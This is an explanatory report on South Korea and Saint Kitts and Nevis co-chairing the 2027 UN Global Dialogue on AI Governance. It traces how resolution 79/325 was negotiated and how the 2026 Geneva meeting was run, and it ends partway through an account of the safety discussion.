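# South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as Co-Chairs of the 2027 UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

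## The appointment and the UN process it belongs to

On 16 October 2026 Khalilur Rahman, the President of the United Nations General Assembly, appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of the Caribbean state of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea as Co-Chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are their countries' permanent representatives, or ambassadors, to the UN. The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting at which governments discuss AI governance with participants from companies, civil society, universities and technical bodies, whom the UN calls stakeholders. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

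The two must prepare the meeting and write a summary of it, as the Co-Chairs of the Geneva meeting did. They must also bring governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, a task their predecessors did not have.

Rahman made the appointment by letter, and the UN announced it on its website. The notice on the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives the date and both ambassadors' names but identifies the President only by title. EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) names Rahman as the letter's author, which is consistent with the UN calendar, since Rahman's term had begun on 8 September. The South Korean news agency Yonhap took the news from the UN's website on Tuesday 20 October, and The Korea Herald published the agency's report the next morning in Seoul as *S. Korea's UN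 envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

The UN writes the South Korean ambassador's name as Jihoon Cha, while The Korea Herald writes Cha Ji-hoon, with the family name first, as is usual in Korean. The UN also refers to South Korea by its official name, the Republic of Korea.

### The General Assembly and its President

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. No country has a veto there, unlike in the Security Council, according to *UN System, Explained* (2025), a guide from the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. The members elect a President each year, and the office rotates among the UN's five regional groups. The Asia-Pacific group's turn came with the 81st session, which opened in September 2026. Rahman, then foreign minister of Bangladesh, won the secret ballot on 2 June by 99 votes to 91 against Andreas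 Kakouris of Cyprus, according to UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly elects Bangladesh's Rahman as next president* (2026). Rahman left the ministry to take up the post, as UN News' *'This is not 1945'* (2026) reported. Rahman's term covers the May meeting and ends in September 2027, just as governments are due to take up the results.

As a candidate for President, Rahman promised in the vision statement on the UN's *President of the 81st Session* page to work with the Secretary-General to focus the Dialogue on "practical guardrails and capacity‑building for developing countries". Capacity-building means help with skills, equipment and institutions. The pledge does not fix the agenda, because the Co-Chairs choose the topics once the President has appointed them.

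How the Assembly makes decisions affects what the Co-Chairs can hope to achieve. Elections to the main UN councils, the budget and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and other questions need a simple majority. According to the UN, however, the Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, without a vote, after delegations negotiate the text in informal consultations. Consensus means that no government objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, even if some dislike the text. Drafters often reach consensus by softening the wording until every delegation can accept it.

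Few General Assembly decisions are binding. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)* lists the exceptions: the UN's regular budget, elections to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. Assembly resolutions on every other subject, including AI, are recommendations. Governments still fight over the wording because a text accepted by all members carries political weight, and diplomats quote it in later negotiations.

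Presidents of the General Assembly hand much of this negotiating to ambassadors, nearly always in pairs. The UN's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 80th session* lists twenty such appointments between September 2025 and March 2026, on matters from the enlargement of the Security Council to road safety, and nineteen of them went to two ambassadors. Some are called co-chairs and others co-facilitators. The St. Kitts and Nevis Consulate General in Toronto's *H.E. Dr. Mutryce A. Williams Recognized for Leadership in Advancing the Revitalization* (2026), an article on another Assembly process that Williams helped to lead, describes the work as guiding consultations, bridging different views and supporting efforts to build consensus. The appointment of 16 October was therefore routine in form, but the process it belongs to sets it apart.

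### The Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

That process goes back to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader UN text, the Pact for the Future. In it, they committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how both would work, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Co-Chairs' authority comes from this four-page resolution.

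The Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation and to share best practices and lessons. It tied the discussions to two aims, closing the digital divides between and within countries and using AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It then named seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including high-performance computing and the skills to use it in developing countries;
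- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the interoperability of governance approaches, meaning whether the rules of different countries can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The Assembly did not rank these subjects. Governments that care most about the safety of advanced systems and those that care most about access to computing power can both find their concern on the list, and neither group has had to concede that the other's comes first. Both will face the question of ranking in the consultations on common understandings, which are supposed to identify priority areas.

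Governments limited the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to the non-military domain, so autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI are outside the Co-Chairs' remit.

The Assembly allowed the Dialogue up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and attached each meeting to an existing UN event. The Geneva meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was held alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, and drew delegations from 163 countries. The New York meeting will be held alongside the 12th UN forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. In the UN's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance Co-Chairs remarks* (2026), Egriselda López of El Salvador, a 2026 Co-Chair, described that forum and the Dialogue as "naturally complementary", since the forum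 also brings governments and stakeholders together to discuss science and policy. Each Dialogue must include a plenary open to stakeholders with a segment for high-level government speakers, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. That programme leaves little time in two days to negotiate a text, so governments will have to do most of the bargaining outside the meeting.

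The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The members elect their own two co-chairs, who have no part in running the Dialogue.

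The Panel's main product is an annual summary report, plus shorter thematic briefs when its members think they are needed. The members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly asked them to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so they may, for example, describe how strong the evidence is that a certain kind of AI system causes harm, but may not tell governments to ban it. The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, and its next annual report should inform the New York meeting.

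In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij describes the Dialogue as political and the Panel as explicitly non-political, and argues that they are most valuable when governments use them together. De Mooij wants the new Co-Chairs to use the Panel's scientific work to guide the consultations. The resolution allows this but does not require it. The Assembly told the Co-Chairs to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and stakeholders' contributions when they seek common understandings, but it did not list the Panel's report. How much the Panel's findings influence the consultations will therefore depend on the Co-Chairs and the delegations.

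### What the Co-Chairs can and cannot do

The President of the UN General Assembly appoints a new pair of Co-Chairs for every Dialogue. One must represent a developing country and the other a developed country. For 2027, Saint Kitts and Nevis is the developing country and South Korea is the developed one. The Assembly gave each pair of Co-Chairs two duties, to choose the main topics before the meeting and to write a summary afterwards.

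Choosing the topics gives the Co-Chairs real power, because the process has seven unranked subjects and two days to discuss them. They decide which subjects share a session and which get their own, and they have a say in who leads the discussion. For Geneva, the first pair invited governments and stakeholders to co-lead the thematic discussions, and reported 366 expressions of interest in a letter of 8 June that the UN (2026) published.

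The summary gives the Co-Chairs a different sort of influence. They write it on their own responsibility, and governments do not negotiate it line by line. The wording of the Geneva summary reflects this. In the version on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the Co-Chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence", which describes what two ambassadors heard in the room. Governments did not sign the summary, so one that disagrees with it has no commitment to withdraw from.

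The Co-Chairs have narrower powers than their title may suggest. Williams and Cha cannot make rules for AI companies or states, or commit a government to anything. Even a text that all 193 members accepted would not automatically become law. The Co-Chairs also cannot settle a dispute by majority, because the Assembly asked for consultations "to agree" and provided for no vote in them. It set out no procedure for what happens if governments fail to agree. The Co-Chairs have no authority over the Scientific Panel's findings, and they do not decide whether the Dialogue continues in its present form. The Assembly reserved that decision for its high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

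The Co-Chairs have modest resources. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support within existing resources and left travel support for participants from developing countries to voluntary donations. At Geneva, staff support came from a joint secretariat of the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's special envoy for digital technologies. The UN's *Setting the Scene* transcript lists the secretariat's heads among those who joined the opening ceremony. The Co-Chairs' own powers are mostly procedural. They can call meetings, present a first draft, and judge when a compromise is close enough to propose. These powers are useful in a negotiation by consensus because delegations tend to amend an existing draft before they write a rival one, but they work only as long as most delegations consider the Co-Chairs fair.

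The 2027 Co-Chairs have a harder task than the 2026 pair did. López and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, whom the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025) appointed on 31 October 2025, had only the two standing duties and could complete both without any government's agreement. Williams and Cha must perform the same duties and also hold intergovernmental consultations to reach common understandings, which will feed into the high-level review in September 2027. The Geneva summary could note differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", but a common understanding requires governments to agree on the wording. The Assembly did not specify what form the common understandings should take, although other pairs of ambassadors on the UN's list have instructions to produce a political declaration. The new Co-Chairs also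 have less time between appointment and the opening of their meeting, 199 days against 248 for the first pair, though the resolution does not require them to finish the consultations by May. The first consultation has already taken place, with about 100 people attending, according to Edaily's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화' 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명 참석* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report of 22 November.

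## How the co-chairs' task was negotiated, 2024 to August 2025

The task of bringing governments to an agreed text was added to the Co-Chairs' role in the draft resolution in May 2025, removed in June and restored in a weaker form by August. In between, governments considered giving the task to other ambassadors, who would have produced a full resolution or a declaration. These earlier drafts help explain much of the wording that Williams and Cha now have to work with.

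### From the Compact to the first draft

In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise. The advisory body wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for AI governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact that month, but left their design for later. In November Philémon Yang, then President of the General Assembly, asked Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain to lead the talks on that design, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

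The two ambassadors, as co-facilitators, held their first consultation with governments on 17 January 2025 and met stakeholders on 18 February. Ten days later they issued an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It provided only for "non-binding outputs" from the Dialogue, in the six official UN languages, and did not mention Co-Chairs.

The Co-Chairs first appeared in the zero draft, the first full version of the resolution, which the co-facilitators released on 19 March. The President would appoint two for each yearly Dialogue, one from a developing and one from a developed country. Governments would not have to agree on anything at the Dialogue. The Co-Chairs would choose the topics, prepare a summary and pass on to the Panel any suggestions from participants relevant to its work.

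The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group, supported non-binding outcomes because participants could then exchange practices and lessons instead of negotiating over wording (ICC, 2025). It disliked the draft's description of the Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", which it thought could suggest separate discussions for governments and for everyone else, and preferred the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". The Assembly later used almost exactly that phrase in paragraph 4 of the resolution, but in paragraph 8 it also ordered consultations among governments, which created the separation ICC had wanted to avoid.

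The CCIA, a trade association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, proposed that the Co-Chairs choose topics on the Panel's recommendation. Governments did not adopt the proposal, and the Co-Chairs can still choose topics that the Panel has not raised.

### Five revisions in eleven weeks

Governments went through the zero draft in five readings between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The co-facilitators issued a first revision on 15 May that gave the Co-Chairs a much larger role. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, the Co-Chairs would hold informal consultations on a declaration on AI governance before each Dialogue in New York, and the General Assembly would adopt the declaration.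 Because the Dialogue would rotate between Geneva and New York, governments would have negotiated a declaration about every second year. The summary also describes a "Plenary on AI", a new General Assembly body that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work.

After three more readings, the co-facilitators withdrew both ideas. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 4 June, they replaced the declaration with "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review of the Compact. The chapter would take into account the 2026 and 2027 Dialogues, but the Co-Chairs would not help negotiate it. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations they planned to start a silence procedure soon after a consultation on 11 June. Under this procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline.

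The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, usually speaks together with China. By mid-June, the two had stated that they could not support the co-facilitators' draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD), reports that they wanted institutions to help developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws, and that they insisted governments come first in global AI governance. GPD also disliked the draft, but because it thought the co-facilitators had cut stakeholders' role too far. It urged that the Dialogue avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes".

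On 24 June the co-facilitators restored a negotiated outcome in the third revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. They asked the President to appoint a separate pair of co-facilitators, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, for adoption before the Compact review. This was the most ambitious option, since members would have adopted a formal decision on AI governance itself. It also left little time, because negotiators would have had to take into account the summary of the 2027 Dialogue and still finish before the review. The plan proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

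In the fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, issued on 17 July, the co-facilitators proposed a declaration "reflecting common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". This phrase had not appeared in earlier published drafts. The co-facilitators of the Compact review would lead "intergovernmental negotiations" on the declaration, which companies, civil society groups and other stakeholders could then endorse. In a letter of the same day, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed the draft under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. on 18 July.

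The text changed again afterwards, so at least one delegation presumably objected. The UN's calendar of the talks ends at the fourth revision and lists no objectors. A fifth revision has the date 1 August in its file name, and Yang sent it to governments later that month as the final draft, with a letter (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). The Assembly therefore probably adopted the fifth revision's paragraph on the follow-up.

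| Version (2025) | Who would lead the work | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Nobody named | "Non-binding outputs" |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Co-Chairs of each Dialogue | A summary |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Co-Chairs, when the Dialogue meets in New York | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt, besides the summary |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Nobody named | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact review |
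| Revision 3, 24 June | Separate co-facilitators | A General Assembly resolution before the review |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Co-facilitators of the Compact review | A negotiated declaration, open to stakeholders' endorsement |
| Revision 5, 1 August | Probably as adopted | Probably as adopted |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue | "Common understandings", in no stated form |

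The drafts do not name delegations, so they show how the wording changed but not who pushed for the changes. Iran later listed a negotiated outcome every two years among the priorities of the Group of 77 and China, which is close to what the co-facilitators proposed in May. The co-facilitators may have taken the idea from the Group, although CADE's summary does not attribute it to anyone.

The last change, from a negotiated declaration to consultations, was plausibly a concession to the United States, whose delegate objected even to the weaker version at the adoption, but there is no proof of this. In the same round, governments restored a limit of two Panel members per nationality, which the co-facilitators had replaced with a limit per affiliation in the fourth revision. Whoever objected in July may have cared more about seats on the Panel than about the declaration.

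### Paragraphs 7 and 8 as adopted

Paragraph 7 covers the Co-Chairs of every Dialogue. The UN General Assembly "invites" its President to appoint them, a softer verb than the zero draft's "requests". The requirement that one Co-Chair come from a developing country and one from a developed country was in the zero draft and in the second, third and fourth revisions. It gives both sides of the UN's main economic divide a role in running the meeting. The Assembly did not define "developing" or "developed", require rotation among regions, or set a deadline for the appointments.

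The Co-Chairs gained some freedom as the drafts grew shorter. The first revision would have required them to consult governments and stakeholders when writing their summary and to pass participants' suggestions to the Panel. The co-facilitators removed both duties in June.

In paragraph 8, the Assembly requires only the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The task will not recur unless governments decide that it should.

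The change from "negotiations" to "consultations" lowered expectations, but less than it may seem, because delegations had bargained over resolution 79/325 itself in informal consultations. Governments also added the words "to agree", which are not in the corresponding paragraph of the fourth revision.

In July the common understandings were to be the content of a declaration. By August governments had removed the declaration without replacing it with another document, leaving only the common understandings. The August wording would allow a short list of priorities, an agreed statement that resembles a declaration in all but name, or a letter in which the Co-Chairs record what governments accepted. These would differ in weight, because a government would find it harder to distance itself from a text that the Assembly had adopted than from two ambassadors' account of an agreement.

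Stakeholders lost the chance to endorse the result. In exchange, the Co-Chairs must take into account "contributions from other stakeholders", which the fourth revision did not require. Companies and civil society groups can therefore try to influence the common understandings beforehand, but only governments will agree on them.

The Assembly also set no deadline for the common understandings. It described them as "an input to the high-level review" of the Compact "and to further discussions". They would therefore lose most of their purpose if governments finished them after the review, though they could still inform later discussions.

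The Co-Chairs must take into account "the summaries of the previous Dialogues". The plural suggests that their consultations could continue after the New York meeting in May until its summary is ready, since only the Geneva meeting will have produced one by then. Alternatively, the plural may be left over from the fourth revision, in which the negotiators were to work for the review itself and could have had both summaries.

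The UN Secretariat could not estimate the cost of the consultations in paragraph 8 because it did not know when or where they would take place or what conference services they would need. For other parts of the resolution, it expected costs of $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding travel. The Secretariat's statement appears in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an unofficial transcript of the adoption meeting produced by speech-recognition software.

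### Topics, meetings and the exclusion of military AI

The co-facilitators also changed the list of subjects for the Dialogue. Their second revision listed six, one of which was simply "capacity gaps". Three weeks later they expanded that entry to cover access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries, and added open-source software, open data and open models as a seventh subject. The Group of 77 and China had called capacity-building their first priority, so the co-facilitators probably expanded the wording in response to the group's complaint about the June draft.

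The timetable in paragraphs 5 and 6 slipped by most of a year. The co-facilitators first planned a Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and another in Geneva in 2026. When the talks took longer than expected, they moved the first full Dialogue to Geneva in 2026 and kept a launch event for September 2025. They called it a "side event" in June and an "informal meeting" in July, with the President of the General Assembly as chair. They dropped the alternation between the two cities in the second revision and restored it in the third. Under the original schedule, the second Dialogue would have taken place in Geneva, a year before the one that Williams and Cha will lead.

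The co-facilitators also broadened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. The zero draft, which CCIA reproduced in full with its edits, did not exclude military AI. In the second revision, the co-facilitators mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. In the third, they applied the limit to the resolution itself, stating that it "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. In the fourth, they extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that version almost word for word.

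The clause excluding AI "for military purposes" is in the resolution's preamble, which normally gives background, but governments wrote it as a restriction on what the two bodies may do. GPD warned in June that such a limit could leave out many dual-use (civilian and military) systems, even where they affect human rights. The adopted wording does not settle whether these systems are excluded. On a plain reading, the Co-Chairs may schedule a discussion of the civilian uses of a general-purpose model that armies also use, but a delegation that wanted a narrower agenda could cite the clause to object.

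Russia defended the exclusion at the adoption. Its delegate wanted the Panel and the Dialogue "strictly limited to the non-military domain". The delegate argued that governments already discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission and in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The statement shows that Russia supported the clause, but not that Russia proposed it.

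### The adoption on 26 August 2025

The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft of resolution 79/325, according to the UN's library record, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Some commentary credits the United States with sponsoring it, probably through confusion with resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that the United States led that resolution and more than 120 other countries backed it. The Assembly mentions the earlier resolution in the preamble of 79/325, which makes the two easier to confuse.

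On 26 August, Yang put the draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it without a vote. Nine delegations then explained their positions. Chan, speaking for both co-facilitators, called the resolution "a carefully crafted balance" between different positions and levels of ambition. Several later speakers were less satisfied with the resolution.

The United States objected to the core of paragraph 8. Its delegate argued that agreeing "to areas of common understanding" through intergovernmental consultation was neither necessary nor compatible with keeping the Dialogue open and frank. The delegate also rejected efforts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance". However, when the United States formally dissociated itself from parts of the text, meaning that it did not consider itself part of the agreement on them, it named only the references to the Sustainable Development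 Goals and to gender, not paragraph 8.

The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote and put its objection on record. It could have forced a vote, as it did later in the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. That vote was 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, with only the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats can refer to their objection to the AI resolution in the consultations, but it does not release the Co-Chairs from their task.

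Argentina went further and dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had done from the Pact for the Future and its annexes. The General Assembly still adopted the resolution by consensus because Argentina did not ask for a vote.

Developing countries had wanted more from the Dialogue than they got. Kenya had negotiated for the Group of 77 and China throughout the talks, and Iraq delivered the group's statement. In it, the group said it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", a real part in nominating Panel members and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework (Group of 77, 2025). It joined the consensus but warned the others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up its core priorities.

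Iran's delegate was blunter about what the Group had failed to obtain, complaining that governments had "largely disregarded" several key demands. These included the negotiated outcome every two years, a plenary in which governments could engage with the Panel, a central role for governments in nominations, and fellowships for developing countries. In May the co-facilitators had proposed both a New York declaration and a Plenary on AI, so the complaint was partly about provisions that had since been dropped from the draft. China aligned itself with the Group but was more positive, welcoming the two new bodies and the UN's leading role in AI governance.

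The European Union had different priorities. Denmark, speaking for its members, named the Panel's scientific independence and stakeholder participation in the Dialogue. It said the process had been "tougher than expected" and the EU was "not entirely satisfied" with the final text, but did not identify the parts the EU disliked. The United Kingdom also stressed the independence of the Panel's members. It argued that the limit of two members per nationality did not entitle any country to a seat, and regretted that governments had to decide without knowing the full cost.

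These statements gave conflicting readings of the Co-Chairs' role before anyone had been appointed. Iran wanted paragraph 8 interpreted in line with the prerogatives of member states, with other participants limited to a supporting role. The EU expected the Dialogue to make progress "building on the experience and knowledge of all stakeholders". Williams and Cha must decide how much weight to give those stakeholders' contributions in an agreement that only governments can make. The resolution's only guidance is to take the contributions into account.

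## The first co-chairs and the Geneva meeting, October 2025 to September 2026

Annalena Baerbock of Germany, then President of the General Assembly, appointed Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar as the Dialogue's first co-chairs on 31 October 2025, two months after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. The co-chairs spent the next eight months asking governments and stakeholders what the meeting should cover and working out how to fit it into two days. They published their summary on 8 September 2026.

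### Six months of consultations

The Co-Chairs began consulting in January 2026 through thematic, regional and online meetings. They also invited written submissions and had received more than 1,500 by July, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society groups sent more submissions than any other kind of stakeholder, and that over half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The Co-Chairs asked for views on AI and on how to structure the Dialogue, which existing work it should build on, and what it could add. At one consultation, MAP-AI, a coalition that promotes stakeholder participation in AI governance, asked for closer coordination with the UN's human rights office and with the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy.

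Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Submissions also gave high priority to transparency, accountability and human oversight, and to AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic implications.

This split may look sharper than it was because of how the Co-Chairs asked the question. According to the response of the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, respondents ticked up to four of the resolution's seven subjects that reflected their priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", without ranking them. The published order presumably shows how many respondents in each group ticked each subject. A government could tick both capacity-building and safety, and one that ticked only capacity-building may have been describing the work it wanted to do. Williams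 and Cha can use the result as a fair guide to where governments would like to start, but it does not reliably show which subjects governments would refuse to call a priority.

More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for the process to continue after July. IT-Online described this as an area of consensus, but the other respondents may have opposed the idea or not raised it.

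### Seven subjects in four clusters

On 1 April the Co-Chairs issued their proposal for the meeting in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. They grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four thematic clusters, each with a two-hour discussion. Only the broad subject of AI's social, economic and other implications had its own cluster.

Some pairings favoured one view of a subject. The Co-Chairs grouped open-source software and open models with capacity-building, which presents openness mainly as a way for poorer countries to get access to AI. The Scientific Panel later warned that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once others can download and retrain it. Safety shared a cluster with interoperability, so discussion of dangerous systems had to share time with discussion of whether different countries' rules can work together.

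By May the Co-Chairs had changed two of the session titles, according to the version on the United Nations website. In the first cluster, they replaced "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" with a list of the six kinds of implications in the resolution. In the third, they changed "responsible and interoperable approaches" to "interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Both edits brought the titles closer to the resolution, which suggests that some delegations read even the titles carefully.

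On 13 May the Co-Chairs invited governments and stakeholders to apply to lead the thematic discussions. Governments had to nominate a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative. Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366 expressions of interest. The joint secretariat did a preliminary analysis, and the Co-Chairs then chose one government minister and one stakeholder for each cluster. They weighed expertise, relevance to the theme, seniority, and the balance of regions, genders and types of stakeholder, according to their letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026).

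| Thematic cluster | Subjects from resolution 79/325 | Government co-lead | Stakeholder co-lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon | Rashid Khan, Yellow.ai |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Dominic Alexander Smith, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
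| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; interoperability of governance approaches | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Óscar López Águeda, Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

Two of the four ministers came from Costa Rica and Spain, whose ambassadors had led the talks on the resolution. None came from the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Khan was the only stakeholder who represented an AI company. The co-leads helped finish the session programmes, opened the discussions, and recorded insights and possible next steps.

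### Civil society's complaints about procedure

Thirty-two civil society organisations wrote to the Co-Chairs on 16 April about the draft note. In their letter, which appears as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they welcomed the clusters as "a good baseline" but were more worried about who would get to speak and whether anyone would have to respond.

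The signatories wanted at least half of the speaking time to go to participants other than governments, in sessions where governments and other participants could answer each other directly. They asked the Co-Chairs to appoint a civil society liaison, who might also help with the summary, and to send out background documents at least seven working days ahead. After the meeting, they wanted the UN to explain how it had dealt with each contribution and to mark where participants agreed and disagreed. They also asked for help with visas, travel and internet access. They presented all these requests as existing UN practice and cited earlier resolutions and processes for many of them.

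The Co-Chairs met some of the requests. By the eve of the meeting, the UN had put all the written submissions on the Dialogue's website, along with a page of insights drawn from them and another on support for participants. Stakeholders could apply for speaking slots through an online form. It is unclear how far the letter prompted these steps. The draft note already included the plan for a government and a stakeholder to lead each thematic discussion, so that plan was not a response to the letter.

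The Co-Chairs gave stakeholders less than half the time in the opening morning's debate. The UN programme allotted two hours to speeches by governments and one hour to a segment for governments and stakeholders together. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, five civil society coalitions praised the Co-Chairs' "careful stewardship" but found that opportunities to engage directly with governments had remained limited. They also thought that women and Indigenous Peoples had been heard too little at the meeting, and that participants had discussed human rights much more in some clusters than in others.

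Some of their complaints were more practical. They asked the secretariat to tell speakers when it put them on the list, and to make changes to panels at least two weeks in advance, which suggests that some speakers had found out late. They also wanted the roles of the Co-Chairs and the cluster leaders explained more clearly. The cluster leaders' varying titles probably added to the confusion. On its website, the UN invited applications for "co-chairs" of the thematic discussions, but the letter of 8 June called them "co-leads" and the coalitions called them "co-facilitators".

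A day after the Dialogue, 180 people from civil society, universities, governments and companies met in Geneva to discuss what should come next. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the breakout groups in one session agreed that AI governance forums had created places to talk but had not shown how stakeholders' input shaped the results. They asked for clearer selection criteria, among other things. López and Tammsaar took part in that session and acknowledged that the process had not yet reached some people.

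### Two days in Geneva

The meeting opened on Monday 6 July at the Palexpo exhibition centre. It began what IISD, a Canadian sustainability think tank, calls Geneva Digital Week. The week also included the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society.

The Co-Chairs had changed the order of the first morning since April. In the draft programme, government representatives spoke before the Scientific Panel presented its report. The final version put the Panel directly after the opening ceremony, so ministers heard the evidence before they spoke, although most had brought prepared speeches. In the afternoon, two thematic discussions ran at the same time, so a country that had sent only one diplomat had to choose between the session on opportunities and the one on AI divides, although both were about development.

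António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. On safety, he wanted common baselines and evaluation methods for the most capable AI systems. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would accept independent oversight and test any system that children can reach, allow no sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human being. He promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power. On transparency, he asked AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land use and to power every data centre with renewable energy by 2030.

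Guterres also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although governments had excluded military AI from the Dialogue. He acknowledged the limit but argued that "AI does not respect that line", because armies use the same models and chips as civilians.

Speakers raised the protection of children throughout the two days. On the second day UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, reported that children adopt AI three times faster than adults, according to an attendee's account from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). Speakers wanted AI systems to meet safety standards comparable to those for medicine, food and aviation. Tammsaar, who was also president of UNICEF's executive board that year, told reporters that governments could perhaps put aside their ideological and political differences on protecting children.

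The safety discussion on the second day also covered advanced systems. According to the United Nations transcript, Finlay, one of its two leaders, began by recalling Guterres's call for common baselines and methods to verify them.

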